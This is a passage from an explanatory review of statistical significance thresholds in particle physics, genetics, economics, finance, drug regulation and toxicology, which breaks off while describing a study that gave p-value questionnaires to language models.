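These reasons are weaker than Rosenfeld's. *Bayes and Frequentism* (2013) lists most of them, along with the embarrassment of withdrawing a spectacular claim, and calls them "not very convincing". *Statistics for Searches at the LHC* (2013) objects that statistical significance isn't designed to compensate for systematic errors, implausibility or the consequences of a false announcement. In 2011, for example, the OPERA experiment in Italy reported, at six sigma, that neutrinos travelled faster than light. The error came mainly from a loose fibre-optic cable.

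Lyons also thought it illogical to apply the same bar to an experiment that measures one quantity as to one that searches thousands of places. He suggested a different standard for each kind of claim, including these:

| Claim | Surprise | Impact | Places searched | Suggested sigma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top quarks produced singly | None | Low | One | 3 |
| Magnetism of the muon differs from theory | Yes | High | One | 4 |
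| Higgs boson | Medium | Very high | A range of masses | 5 |
| Supersymmetric particles | Yes | Very high | Very many | 7 |
| Gravitational waves | None | High | Enormously many | 7 |
| Neutrinos faster than light | Enormous | Enormous | One | More than 8 |

He offered the numbers to start a discussion. They apply after some correction for the places searched. He also considered a version of Jeffrey's advice, in which physicists would just report p-values, but he expected his colleagues to keep wanting a yes-or-no answer.

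He also objects that a cutoff that makes sense for a small dataset can be badly wrong for a large one, as with the larger blood-pressure trial in the previous section. Suppose a theory without a new particle predicts one event, a theory with it predicts ten, and physicists see ten. That is a five-sigma result, and it strongly favours the particle. They then collect ten times as much data, so the predictions become 10 and 100, and see 31 events. This is also slightly more than five sigma, but because 31 is so far below 100, the data now favour the theory without the particle by about 100 million to one.

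Physicists have applied the five-sigma standard flexibly. According to *Signal Significance in Particle Physics*, the two teams looking for the top quark at the Tevatron, an American collider, declined to claim a discovery with p-values around 0.001. They claimed it after roughly doubling their data, when the p-values were 0.000001 and 0.000002 (about 4.8 and 4.6 sigma). Physicists also often accept three sigma as "evidence" for a process that the established theory predicts, such as the production of Higgs bosons in pairs.

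Physicists need only 95% confidence, a one-sided p-value of 0.05, to rule out a particle. Grosso and colleagues argue that this is enough because if physicists wrongly exclude a particle, someone can still find it later with more data. Physicists use this loose threshold for exclusions and a very strict one for discoveries in the same paper, because they think a wrong exclusion is much easier to correct than a false discovery.

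The best-known five-sigma claim is the discovery of the Higgs boson. On 4 July 2012, the teams running the ATLAS and CMS detectors at CERN's Large Hadron Collider presented their results, and the ATLAS spokesperson reported "clear signs of a new particle, at the level of 5 sigma" (CERN, 2012). CMS's *Observation of a New Particle with a Mass of 125 GeV* (2012) put the chance of background alone producing an excess of events this large at about one in three million.

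These were local significances, which measure how unlikely a bump is at the mass where it appeared. The global significance allows for bumps anywhere in the search range. ATLAS reported 5.9 sigma locally and 5.1 globally, so the global p-value was a hundred times larger. CMS reported 5.0 sigma locally, so its global significance must have been below five. Grosso and colleagues think physicists should apply the five-sigma standard to the global significance, because they can now calculate the correction for searching a range of masses and no longer need a large margin in its place.

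The difference between local and global significance mattered in December 2015, when the ATLAS and CMS teams both reported an excess of photon pairs at a mass of about 750 GeV, six times that of the Higgs boson. In *Search for resonances in diphoton events at √s=13 TeV*, ATLAS Collaboration (2016) gave the excess a local significance of up to 3.9 sigma (a p-value of about 1 in 21,000) and a global significance of 2.1 sigma (about 1 in 56). *Physics at the LHC Run-2 and Beyond* (2016) explains that, to calculate the global significance, the team simulated many experiments with no new particle and recorded the largest excess in each, at whatever mass and width it occurred. CMS's 2015 data showed at most 2.9 sigma locally and less than 1 sigma globally.

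Theorists tried to explain the 750 GeV bump in LHC data even though it fell short of five sigma. *LHC 750 GeV Diphoton excess in a radiative seesaw model* (2015) begins by stating that the two experiments had "announced the observation of a new resonance", then gives the low global significances. Physicists had posted some 500 papers trying to explain the bump by the time the teams reported in August 2016 that it had vanished, according to *And so to bed for the 750 GeV bump* (Commissariat, 2016). The teams had analysed nearly five times as much data by then, according to Scientific American's *Hope for a New Particle Fizzles at the LHC*.

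The five-sigma standard stopped ATLAS and CMS from claiming a discovery, but it did not prevent the wasted research that people often cite as the harm of a false discovery. In most psychology journals, ATLAS's result would have counted as significant even after the correction, because 1 in 56 is below 0.05. *The Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox and Discovery Criteria in High Energy Physics* (2013) remarks that many physicists don't know why their field adopted five sigma, and that some may apply it without much thought.

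### Genome-wide significance

Geneticists tightened their threshold after many of their findings failed to replicate. Until the mid-2000s they mostly studied "candidate genes", which they thought likely to affect a disease, and often accepted results at 0.05. *Genetic risk factors of ME/CFS* describes a chronic fatigue syndrome study that compared nine DNA variants in 40 patients and 42 healthy people. Four variants passed 0.05, but none would have passed after correction for nine tests. None of the four replicated in a much larger British dataset, where their p-values ranged from 0.71 to 0.97. *Genetic studies of Crohn's disease* cites an estimate that as many as 95% of candidate-gene findings for complex traits in that era were false. It also lists small samples and publication bias as causes, so the threshold was not solely responsible.

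Genome-wide association studies test positions across the whole genome, without choosing genes in advance. They use a threshold of 0.00000005 (5 × 10⁻⁸), which is 0.05 divided by a million. Risch and Merikangas first proposed it in *The Future of Genetic Studies of Complex Human Diseases* (1996), before such studies were possible. They assumed 100,000 genes with five variants each and two tests per variant, one for each of its forms, for a total of a million tests.

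Humans turned out to have far fewer genes than assumed, but later estimates of the threshold came out close to the original. Neighbouring variants tend to be inherited together, so many of the tests repeat one another. The HapMap project, which mapped common variants, estimated that testing all of them in a stretch of 500,000 DNA letters amounts to about 150 independent tests, or about 900,000 across the genome's roughly 6,000 such stretches. In *Estimation of significance thresholds for genomewide association scans*, Dudbridge and Gusnanto (2008) took the DNA of about 3,000 British people, repeatedly split these people at random into fake patients and fake controls, and recorded the smallest p-values that chance produced. Extrapolating to every variant in the genome gave a threshold of 7.2 × 10⁻⁸.

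The Wellcome Trust Case Control Consortium, a large British study, reached a threshold of 5 × 10⁻⁷ in 2007 by considering plausibility. It assumed that ten of a million independent regions affect a disease, so the odds that any given region does are about 1 in 100,000. With 50% power, the odds that a significant region is real are

(1/100,000) × 0.5 / alpha.

The consortium wanted ten true positives for every false positive, which requires an alpha of 5 × 10⁻⁷. *Rejection odds and rejection ratios* reports that nearly all of the 21 associations the consortium found have since replicated.

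The two approaches are closely related. If a fixed number of regions affect a disease, then the more regions there are to test, the less likely each is to be one of them. Dudbridge and Gusnanto give the example of testing a single variant, picked at random, and getting a p-value of exactly 0.05. No correction for multiple testing applies to a single test, but they call it absurd to claim an association that nobody had reason to expect. They reckon that standard thresholds make sense only when the odds against an effect are between even and about ten to one.

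The stricter threshold made real associations harder to detect. Geneticists compensated with larger samples, in some studies more than 100,000 people, but few psychologists could do the same.

Researchers also use the threshold out of habit. Chen, Boehnke and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the genome-wide significance threshold for common variant GWAS*, tested looser alternatives, including 5 × 10⁻⁷. Newer studies also test many more variants, which is a reason to tighten it. *Genome-wide association study identifying novel risk variants associated with glycaemic traits*, a study of people in Africa, acknowledges this and notes that there has been little work on thresholds for different populations. The study used the standard threshold because it found no consensus on a replacement, and it warned that some of its significant results might not be significant under a revised threshold.

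### Stars in economics and a higher bar in finance

Economists traditionally put one star beside an estimate with p below 0.10, two for p below 0.05 and three for p below 0.01. In psychology, one star usually means p below 0.05, so it marks a stricter threshold than it does in economics.

Economics has no well-known founding argument for its 0.10 threshold like Rosenfeld's for five sigma. The threshold could be defended on the grounds that economists often can't collect more data (a country has only so many recessions) and a stricter one would make them miss more real effects. But papers that star results at the 0.10 level seldom make this argument, so the threshold is better described as a habit.

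Finance researchers, who often test for patterns in the same historical stock prices, have argued for a stricter threshold. In *… and the Cross-Section of Expected Returns*, Harvey, Liu and Zhu (2016) collected 316 "factors", such as company size, that had been proposed to explain why some stocks earn more than others. Researchers had presumably tried many more without publishing them. Harvey and colleagues concluded that a new factor needs a t-statistic (the estimate divided by its standard error) above 3, instead of the usual 2. They would accept a lower t-statistic for a factor that follows from economic theory, because it is more plausible before testing.

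In *Is There a Replication Crisis in Finance?*, Jensen, Kelly and Pedersen (2023) argued that there was not, finding that most published factors replicate and also work in new data from 93 countries. Many factors are variations on the same few themes, so evidence for one supports the others. A correction based only on the number of tests would instead raise the threshold with each added variation.

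The table converts the thresholds to one-sided p-values, which makes them comparable.

| Field | Threshold | One-sided p | Stated reason | Kind of reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology and much of biology | p < 0.05, two-sided | 0.025 | Convenient, and about two standard deviations | Habit |
| Particle physics, discovery | Five sigma | 0.0000003 | Many places searched, unknown systematic errors, implausible claims, costly false discoveries | Mainly number of tests, then plausibility and cost |
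| Particle physics, exclusion | 95% confidence | 0.05 | Others can correct a wrong exclusion later | Cost of error |
| Genetics, genome-wide studies | p < 5 × 10⁻⁸, two-sided | 0.000000025 | 0.05 divided by about a million tests | Number of tests |
| Genetics, Wellcome Trust study of 2007 | p < 5 × 10⁻⁷, two-sided | 0.00000025 | Few regions affect a disease | Prior plausibility |
| Economics, one star | p < 0.10, two-sided | 0.05 | Rarely any | Habit |
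| Finance, new factors (proposed) | t > 3 | 0.0013 | Hundreds of factors already tried | Number of tests |

The seriousness of a mistake, which Rudner thought every scientist must weigh, is the main reason for the threshold in only one row of the table. Most fields that gave a reason for a strict threshold based it on the number of tests. Researchers can agree on that number more easily than on how bad a mistake would be, although they still have to decide which tests to count.

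### The dispute over change

In a 2016 statement, the American Statistical Association advised scientists not to base conclusions or policy only on whether a p-value passes a threshold. It did not recommend a universal threshold, and statisticians and scientists soon disagreed about what should replace 0.05.

*Redefine Statistical Significance* (Benjamin, Berger and colleagues, 2018) proposed a threshold of 0.005 for claims of new discoveries and the label "suggestive" for results between 0.005 and 0.05. If researchers test ten false hypotheses for every true one, with 80% power, about 38% of their significant results are false at a threshold of 0.05, compared with about 6% at 0.005. Keeping the same power at 0.005 requires about 70% more participants. The proposal covered fields that use 0.05 and did not change the stricter thresholds in physics and genetics.

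By the cost formula in the previous section, a test with alpha at 0.005 and 80% power has a K of about 36. If the odds against an effect are ten to one, the new threshold implies that a false positive is 3.6 times as bad as a false negative, while 0.05 implies that it is only about half as bad. Someone who thinks that false positives are worse and that most tested hypotheses are false has a good argument for the change. But the argument doesn't apply in a field where most hypotheses are true or where data are very expensive.

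Lakens, Adolfi and colleagues (2018) made this objection in *Justify Your Alpha*. They argued that researchers should choose a threshold for each study, explain it and record it before seeing the data. Their proposal revives Neyman and Pearson's advice but gives up the shared standard that Wilholt valued, because readers would have to judge each team's reasons. Recording the threshold in advance prevents researchers from loosening it to fit a result, but a team that hopes for a positive result could still choose a loose one at the start.

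McShane, Gal and colleagues argued in *Abandon Statistical Significance* (2019) that researchers should drop the threshold, treat the p-value as a continuous measure and consider it alongside the study's design, data quality and the plausibility of the mechanism. The same year, more than 800 people signed a comment in *Nature* by Amrhein, Greenland and McShane, who had found that about half of 791 articles wrongly took a non-significant result to mean no effect. John Ioannidis, a critic of weak research methods, replied that without rules fixed in advance, researchers would find it even easier to claim whatever they liked. In 2021, a task force convened by the ASA's president also defended significance tests, provided that people apply and interpret them properly.

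Journals have changed less than the debate might suggest, and mostly in how authors report results. *Basic and Applied Social Psychology* banned p-values in 2015. A later review found conclusions in several of its articles that the data would not have supported under the old rules, which gives some weight to Ioannidis's worry. *Political Analysis* dropped p-values from its tables in 2018. The *New England Journal of Medicine* told authors in 2019 to report estimates and confidence intervals without p-values when they had not planned a correction for multiple testing. The American Economic Association asks authors not to use significance stars. Few journals have adopted 0.005, and 0.05 remains the usual default in the fields that already used it.

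### The mark that thresholds leave on published results

When journals and researchers prefer significant results, the threshold affects the published numbers. In *Star Wars: The Empirics Strike Back* (2016), Brodeur, Lé and colleagues collected 50,000 tests from three leading economics journals. They found fewer p-values between 0.10 and 0.25, and more just below 0.05 (a test statistic just above 1.96), than there should be if researchers published everything. In that case, the number of results should fall smoothly as the test statistics get larger.

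Journals' rejection of weak results could explain a shortage of large p-values, but not a surplus just below the threshold. Brodeur and colleagues concluded that some researchers had tried several versions of an analysis and kept one that reached significance. They estimated that this practice accounts for 10% to 20% of barely significant results.

In *Methods Matter* (2020), Brodeur, Cook and Heyes examined more than 21,000 tests from 25 economics journals. They found that the extent of p-hacking and publication bias varied greatly with the research method. The problem was worst for instrumental variables, a technique that estimates a cause's effect by using an outside influence on that cause and leaves researchers many choices. It was milder for randomised trials. They found no sign of improvement over time.

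Medical research shows a similar gap. Van Zwet and Cator (2021) plotted more than a million test statistics from the summaries of medical articles and found strikingly few between −2 and 2, the range of non-significant results. Some of the missing results never become papers. Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits (2014) followed 221 social science experiments that had all gone through the same survey programme, so they knew about the unpublished ones. Researchers were 60 percentage points more likely to write up strong results than null ones, so many null results were evidently dropped before they reached a journal.

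Some journals now accept papers before the results are known, a format called a registered report, so that the results don't affect which papers are published. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary articles. The results supported the first hypothesis in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the ordinary articles. Researchers may choose riskier hypotheses for registered reports, but that probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

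Language models learn far more from ordinary articles than from registered reports, which are recent and rare. They could learn from the ordinary articles a cutoff near 1.96 and a false idea of how often hypotheses are true. Someone who took 96% as the share of true hypotheses, and thought both errors equally bad, would get a K of about 0.04. For a trial with δ = 2.8, the best one-sided alpha would then be about 0.4, which is too lenient to be much of a test. With 44% instead of 96%, the best alpha would be about 0.07.

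## Thresholds set by regulators in toxicology and drug approval

Researchers can leave a doubtful result for others to check, but a drug regulator has to decide whether patients may have the drug. Regulators have therefore written down how much evidence they require and, in some cases, why. A strict cutoff helps protect patients from useless drugs, but in a test for cancer risk it can miss a harmful one, so regulators use different cutoffs for effectiveness and cancer risk.

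### Two trials, each below 0.05

Since 1962, US law has required companies to provide "substantial evidence" that a drug works before the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve it. The law defines this as evidence from "adequate and well-controlled investigations" but sets no p-value threshold. The FDA took the plural "investigations" to mean at least two trials, and in practice expected each to show a benefit with a two-sided p-value below 0.05.

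Only results in the drug's favour can lead to approval, and they account for half of the two-sided 0.05 threshold. A drug that doesn't work therefore has a 0.025 chance of passing one trial and a 0.025 × 0.025 = 0.000625 chance of passing two independent trials. That is 1 in 1,600, or about 3.2 sigma, which is far looser than five sigma but 40 times stricter than the threshold for one trial.

One large trial can guard against chance more efficiently than two smaller ones. If each of two trials has 90% power, a working drug passes both 81% of the time. Putting the same patients into one trial and requiring 3.2 sigma would give the same false-positive rate and 91% power. But a second trial can expose a flaw in the first, which a smaller p-value cannot do. In its draft guidance for companies, *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026),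 the FDA warns that two identical trials can share a flaw. It suggests, for example, testing a diabetes drug once in patients who only diet and exercise, and once in patients who already take two or three other drugs.

The figure of 1 in 1,600 also holds only if the company ran just two trials. If it ran five trials of a useless drug and could submit any two that succeeded, the chance of at least two successes would be about 1 in 170. To guard against this, the agency considers every relevant trial. A sound trial that rules out a meaningful benefit can cast doubt on the successful ones.

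### Exceptions to the two-trial rule

Since 1997, the law has also let the FDA accept one adequate and well-controlled trial together with "confirmatory evidence", such as laboratory work on how the drug acts or trials of similar drugs. *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* (Prasad and Makary, 2026) reports that most approvals of cancer drugs have relied on a single trial. Makary was then the agency's commissioner, and Prasad ran its centre for vaccines and other biological products. They cite imatinib, a leukaemia drug that the agency approved in 2001 because it improved patients' blood counts. Deaths from the disease later fell sharply as doctors adopted it.

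The blood counts used to evaluate imatinib were a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that researchers expect to predict how patients will fare. Under its accelerated approval programme, the FDA accepts surrogates that are "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit, such as tumour shrinkage instead of survival. The agency still requires substantial evidence, so a company can't simply submit a weaker p-value. The extra uncertainty is about whether the surrogate predicts the outcomes patients care about, which a p-value for the surrogate can't measure.

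Researchers studying rare diseases, which US law defines mainly as those affecting fewer than 200,000 Americans, have trouble finding enough patients. If a trial is designed to have 80% power at the usual one-sided threshold of 0.025 but recruits only a quarter of the planned patients, its power falls to 29%. Loosening the threshold to 0.10 would raise it to 55%. FDA allows for a looser threshold for rare diseases, particularly if the disease is severe and has no good treatment. It reasons that greater uncertainty may be acceptable when the alternative is to reject or delay an effective therapy, and it notes that many patients in these circumstances say they would accept less certainty in return for earlier access.

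### One trial as the default

In February 2026, Prasad and Makary announced that one trial with confirmatory evidence would become the default for new drugs. They accepted that the old rule of two trials reduces false positives among inert substances from 250 in 10,000 to about 6. But they argued that companies now know much more about how a drug works before the final trials, and so no longer test inert substances blindly. They added that more trials don't help if all of them use a poor comparison treatment or a dubious endpoint.

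The strength of their argument depends on how many of the drugs that reach final trials work. Assuming 90% power in every trial, the share of passing drugs that do not work is as follows.

| Drugs tested that work | Useless share after one trial | Useless share after two trials |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 2.7% | 0.08% |
| 1 in 10 | 20% | 0.7% |
| 1 in 50 | 58% | 3.6% |

If half the drugs tested work, a second trial removes few false positives, and the estimated $30 million to $150 million it costs may be better spent elsewhere. If only one in ten works, a fifth of the drugs that pass a single trial do not work. Confirmatory evidence is supposed to show that a drug belongs in the first row of the table. But nobody knows how often persuasive biological explanations are wrong, whereas a trial's error rate is known, and drugs with well-understood mechanisms also fail.

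*Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reported that former senior officials objected to how FDA had developed and announced its single-trial policy. According to BioSpace's *FDA's One Trial Policy Not a Revolution but a Potentially Risky Evolution*, one worry is that for common conditions such as diabetes, even a large, well-run trial may not reveal all of a drug's benefits and risks. FDA cautions that a trial can be big enough to show that a drug works but too small or too short to show that it is safe.

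The agency published draft guidance in June 2026, after the announcement, and took comments until 22 September. Under the draft, which is not binding, a company with one trial generally needs either strong confirmatory evidence, usually from related trials, or a "highly persuasive" trial. The agency expects a highly persuasive trial to measure an important outcome, such as death or irreversible harm, and to give consistent results across secondary endpoints and groups of patients. It may still recommend a second trial if, for instance, the first left out age groups that will use the drug. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026), a law firm's analysis, suggests that the agency may now have to justify asking for a second trial.

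The draft also changes how the agency explains its significance threshold. FDA calls a one-sided 0.025 "common" but says the right level for a single highly persuasive trial depends on the probability, before the trial, that the drug works. If that probability is low, perhaps because scientists don't understand the disease well, 0.025 may produce too many false positives. In other cases a looser level may be acceptable, depending on the consequences of each kind of error and on how large a trial is feasible. The prior probability and the consequences of each error together determine K, which sets the cutoff with the lowest expected loss.

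The agency gives no numbers, and Arnold & Porter suggests that companies ask for examples of when it would want a stricter or a looser threshold. The table above provides an example of when a stricter one would be needed. If only one in ten tested drugs works, a single trial with 90% power would need a one-sided alpha of about 0.003 to keep the share of useless drugs among those that pass at 2.7%.

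### Thresholds for a probability that the drug works

A company can also ask the FDA to judge a trial by the probability that the drug works, as Jeffrey would have preferred. This requires Bayesian statistics, in which researchers combine the trial's data with a prior, a probability distribution that represents what they knew before the trial. *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products*, an FDA draft from January 2026, describes a typical rule for success, in which the probability that the effect exceeds some minimum must be higher than a cutoff.

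The verdict then depends on the prior as well as the cutoff. Suppose the drug in the blood-pressure trial, where the standard error is 2 mmHg, passes only if there is a 97.5% probability that it lowers pressure at all. If the researchers assume no prior knowledge, a drop of 3.6 mmHg gives 96.4%, so the drug fails, as it would in an ordinary one-sided test at 0.025. If a small earlier trial had found a drop of 4 mmHg with a standard error of 3, combining the two would give 98.7%, and the drug would pass. The prior can also count against a drug. A drop of 4.4 mmHg gives 98.6% without prior knowledge, so the drug passes. But if several similar drugs have failed, the researchers might use a sceptical prior centred on no effect, with a standard deviation of 2 mmHg, which lowers the probability to 94%, and the drug fails.

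The FDA has already accepted a prior that helps a drug's case. When it approved Rebyota, a treatment for recurrent gut infections, in 2022, the main analysis of the final trial formally included data from an earlier trial.

FDA describes three ways to choose the cutoff. A company can set it so that an ineffective drug would pass 2.5% of the time, which keeps the old standard. It can interpret the probability directly and judge whether, say, a 2% chance that the drug is ineffective is small enough in that setting. Or it can assign losses to approving an ineffective drug and rejecting an effective one, and choose the cutoff that minimises the expected loss. This last method is the calculation described in the section on weighing errors, and FDA includes it only as an option.

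### An optimal threshold for each disease

In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) did this kind of calculation for 25 of the deadliest diseases in the United States. They concluded that the usual one-sided 2.5% threshold is far too strict for pancreatic cancer, where the best threshold is between 23.9% and 27.8%, and somewhat too loose for prostate cancer, where the best is between 1.2% and 1.5%.

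An earlier version, Montazerhodjat and Lo's *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (2015), sets out the model's measures of harm in detail. It equates the harm of rejecting a working drug with the severity of the disease, calculated by adding deaths to years lived with disability in 2010 and dividing by the number of people who had the disease or died of it. Pancreatic cancer scored 0.71 and prostate cancer 0.05. The harm of approving a useless drug comes from its side effects, which Montazerhodjat and Lo set at 0.07 for every disease by applying the same measure to the adverse effects of medical treatment in general.

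Running the trial causes harm too. Participants may take a useless drug with side effects, and every extra participant delays a working drug for everyone else. Montazerhodjat and Lo assumed that a drug has a 50% chance of working, and that a working drug improves the outcome by an eighth of a standard deviation. They then searched for the combination of trial size and cutoff with the lowest expected harm.

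| Disease | Severity | Patients in each group | Best one-sided alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 1,027 | 27.9% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 1,300 | 16.6% |
| Alzheimer's disease | 0.18 | 1,845 | 5.1% |
| HIV/AIDS | 0.10 | 2,087 | 2.8% |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 2,387 | 1.3% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 2,414 | 1.2% |

These numbers follow from the cutoff formula in the section on weighing errors, where K is the harm of approving a useless drug divided by the harm of missing a working one. For pancreatic cancer, K is 0.07/0.71, or about 0.1, so missing a working drug is about ten times as bad as approving a useless one. For prostate cancer, K is about 1.4, so the two errors are nearly equally bad. The strict threshold for prostate cancer comes mostly from the size of the trial. Even if K were exactly 1, the best alpha for a trial that large would be 1.5%. The strict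 threshold therefore does not show that false positives are especially harmful in milder diseases.

The 27.9% figure for pancreatic cancer depends heavily on the assumed chance that a drug works. If one drug in ten works, instead of one in two, K rises to about 0.9, and the best alpha for a trial of the same size falls to about 8%. In an example from Montazerhodjat and Lo, the drug has a 60% chance of working and the best alpha is 51.2%, so a useless drug would be more likely to pass than to fail.

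A more basic problem is that the model overstates the harm of missing a working drug. It assumes that a correct approval leaves no harm from the disease, as though the drug cured everyone, so it counts the full severity of the disease as the harm of a missed one. But the drug in the model has only a small effect, and most patients who took it would still be ill. If it removed a tenth of the burden of pancreatic cancer, K would be about 1 instead of 0.1, and the best alpha would again be about 8%. That is still more than three times the conventional threshold, so the argument for leniency in deadly diseases still holds, but it is much weaker.

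The single figure for side effects is also crude, since some cancer drugs are much more toxic than the average treatment. The model leaves out the money that patients and insurers spend on useless drugs, and how companies would react to a lenient threshold. If more than a quarter of useless drugs passed, companies would have a reason to test more drugs that are unlikely to work, which would lower the share of tested drugs that work. That would raise K and make the threshold too lenient by the model's own standard.

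Montazerhodjat and Lo proposed that a board including patients, doctors and companies estimate the harm done by each type of error. They wanted the FDA to treat these estimates as one input among several, and not to apply the paper's numbers mechanically.

### Tumours in rats and mice

In toxicology, a false positive means declaring a safe substance harmful. The manufacturer bears most of the loss, though patients may also lose a useful drug. A false negative exposes people to a substance that causes cancer. A strict alpha therefore protects the public in efficacy trials, but in safety tests it protects the manufacturer.

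To find out whether a drug causes cancer, companies usually give it to rats and mice for about two years, at several doses, with some 50 animals of each sex in each group. Pathologists then examine the organs for tumours. Statisticians can run a trend test, which asks whether tumours become more frequent as the dose rises, or a pairwise test, which compares one dose group with the untreated controls. In a 2001 draft guidance, the FDA recommended these one-sided cutoffs for a standard set of studies in both species:

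| Test | Rare tumour (in 1% of controls or fewer) | Common tumour |
|---|---|---|
| Trend across doses | 0.025 | 0.005 |
| One dose against controls | 0.05 | 0.01 |

The cutoffs differ because chance produces far more false alarms with common tumours. If none of 50 control animals has a particular tumour, five cases among 50 treated animals give a p-value of 0.028, while four cases do not reach 0.05. If the drug is harmless and the tumour occurs naturally in 1% of animals, five or more cases will appear in the treated group less than once in 5,000 studies. Even a 0.05 cutoff therefore produces very few false positives for rare tumours.

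For a tumour that occurs in 20% of animals, a test at 0.05 gives a false positive a few percent of the time. Researchers repeat such tests for many tumour types, in males and females of two species, which raises the chance of at least one false positive. With the stricter cutoffs for common tumours, that chance is about 10% across the whole set of studies. The FDA accepted a much higher rate here than under its two-trial rule for efficacy, where it is 0.06%.

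Applying the strict 0.01 cutoff to rare tumours would make the tests miss many more carcinogens, because a significant result would require seven cases instead of five. A drug that gives the tumour to 10% of animals would produce at least five cases 57% of the time, but at least seven only 23% of the time.

Even at the looser cutoff, the absence of a significant result is weak evidence of safety. If a drug gave the tumour to one animal in 20, a study like this one would reach the five cases needed for significance only about 10% of the time. The same cancer rate in patients would be a disaster. Toxicologists therefore use doses much higher than people take, which makes effects easier to see. They then have to estimate what happens at low doses, where no affordable study could detect the harm directly.

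### Douglas's dioxin case

Heather Douglas's 2000 paper on inductive risk is about this problem. Dioxins are toxic by-products of burning waste and of some industrial processes. In 1978, Dow Chemical researchers led by Richard Kociba published a two-year study in which they fed rats the most potent dioxin. The female rats developed liver tumours, and regulators used the result to estimate the risk to people.

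Pathologists disagreed about which liver slides showed tumours. Robert Squire re-read the slides for the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) in 1980. In 1990 a panel of pathologists read them again, with funding from the paper industry, whose mills released dioxins. By then pathologists had revised their criteria for classifying liver tumours.

| Daily dose (micrograms per kg of body weight) | Dow, 1978 | Squire, 1980 | Industry-funded panel, 1990 |
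|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 of 86 | 16 of 86 | 2 of 86 |
| 0.001 | 3 of 50 | 8 of 50 | 1 of 50 |
| 0.01 | 18 of 50 | 27 of 50 | 9 of 50 |
| 0.1 | 34 of 48 | 33 of 47 | 18 of 45 |

Douglas argued that a pathologist who can't tell whether a borderline slide shows a tumour faces the same choice as someone setting a significance level. Calling borderline slides cancerous misses fewer real tumours but raises more false alarms. Dioxin would then look more dangerous, regulators would be stricter, and industry would pay more. Calling the slides harmless shifts the risk to the public. She argued that scientists who know this should take the consequences into account.

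The same trade-off applies when toxicologists choose the significance level itself, and a strict level shifts risk to the public. The level also affects the shape of the relationship they see between dose and cancer. If a small increase in cancer at a low dose falls short of significance, they may count it as no response. The data then seem to support a threshold model, in which dioxin is harmless below a certain dose, over a linear model, in which the risk shrinks with the dose but never reaches zero. Industry would generally prefer the threshold model because it permits higher exposures.

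In these data, though, the choice between 0.05 and 0.01 makes little difference, because the middle dose gives a p-value below 0.005 in all three readings and none of them shows an increase at the lowest dose. The size of the effect does depend on the reading. The tumour rate at the middle dose exceeds the control rate by 26 percentage points in Dow's reading, 35 in Squire's and 16 in the panel's.

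Results at the lowest dose can't show which model is right either. That dose is a tenth of the middle dose, so the linear model predicts an excess of roughly 2 to 4 percentage points, or one or two extra tumours among 50 rats. That is too few to distinguish from chance at any reasonable significance level. It would be correct to report "no significant increase at the lowest dose", but inferring from this that the dose was safe would mean assuming the threshold model.

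Uygun Tunç and Tunç, who reject the inductive risk argument, agree that studies like this had too few animals to tell the models apart, and that larger studies are expensive. They object that bringing in social values ends such a dispute without answering the scientific question. That is a fair point about which model is true, but the EPA had to set limits on dioxin before anyone could answer that question, and its choice of model would put the risk of a mistake mainly on either the public or industry.

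### Moving a cutoff to another setting

The FDA's traditional standard was two trials, each with p < 0.05, for a joint false-positive rate of 1 in 1,600, so a single trial with p = 0.04 would not meet it. The meaning of the 0.05 threshold also depends on companies specifying the main analysis in advance and the agency considering all the relevant trials. A p-value of 0.04 from someone who tried ten analyses of an existing dataset is much weaker evidence.

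AI scientists might also use the efficacy threshold to judge safety. Suppose 20 of 1,000 patients on a new drug have heart attacks, compared with 10 of 1,000 on a placebo. The two-sided p-value is 0.07, so the difference is not significant by the efficacy rule. But the data are compatible with anything from almost no effect to two extra heart attacks for every 100 patients. A careful doctor would want more data before calling the drug safe.

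The FDA chose the 0.005 cutoff for common tumours in rodent studies because researchers run so many tests on them, not because toxicologists consider false alarms especially harmful or have a stricter convention than medicine. Applying 0.005 to a single outcome chosen in advance, such as one rare tumour, would miss carcinogens and give almost no protection against false alarms.

Bayesian cutoffs can mislead because a 2% chance that a drug is ineffective is easy to mistake for a p-value of 0.02. The FDA notes that "false positive" also changes meaning. The false-positive rate in an ordinary test is the share of ineffective drugs that pass, while in a Bayesian analysis it is the share of passing drugs that are ineffective.

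## Questionnaire experiments on how models read p-values

One way to find someone's implicit threshold is to describe the same result several times with slightly different p-values and see where their answer changes. According to *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a 1963 study asked 19 psychology researchers and graduate students how strongly they believed findings at 14 different p-values, and their belief rose as p-values fell. A 1986 survey of 85 people found a sudden drop in belief around the conventional thresholds, which psychologists call a cliff effect. A later study of only 18 people suggested that the cliff at 0.05 had been overstated.

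McShane and Gal (2016), in *Blinding Us to the Obvious?*, ran a larger survey of researchers published in leading journals, 376 of them by the review's count. McShane and Gal (2017), in *Statistical Significance and the Dichotomization of Evidence*, put similar questions to statisticians, with 257 participants. Participants read a summary of an invented experiment comparing two treatments, with a p-value either above or below 0.05. They were much more likely to say that the better-performing treatment was better when the p-value was below 0.05, even when the question asked only which group had the higher average. They also paid little attention to the size of the difference. The statisticians did the same, though somewhat less often.

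### The same questions for language models

In *Artificial intelligence and dichotomania*, McShane, Gal and Duhachek (2025) gave these questions to twelve versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude in August and September 2024, and later to o3-mini, an early OpenAI model that reasons through a problem before it answers. They use "dichotomania" to mean sorting results into significant and non-significant and then treating the two groups as different in kind.

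They asked three questions:

- **Description.** Terminal cancer patients wrote daily about either their own blessings or other people's misfortunes. The first group lived 8.2 months on average after diagnosis and the second 7.5. Was the first group's average greater, smaller or no different, or is it impossible to tell?
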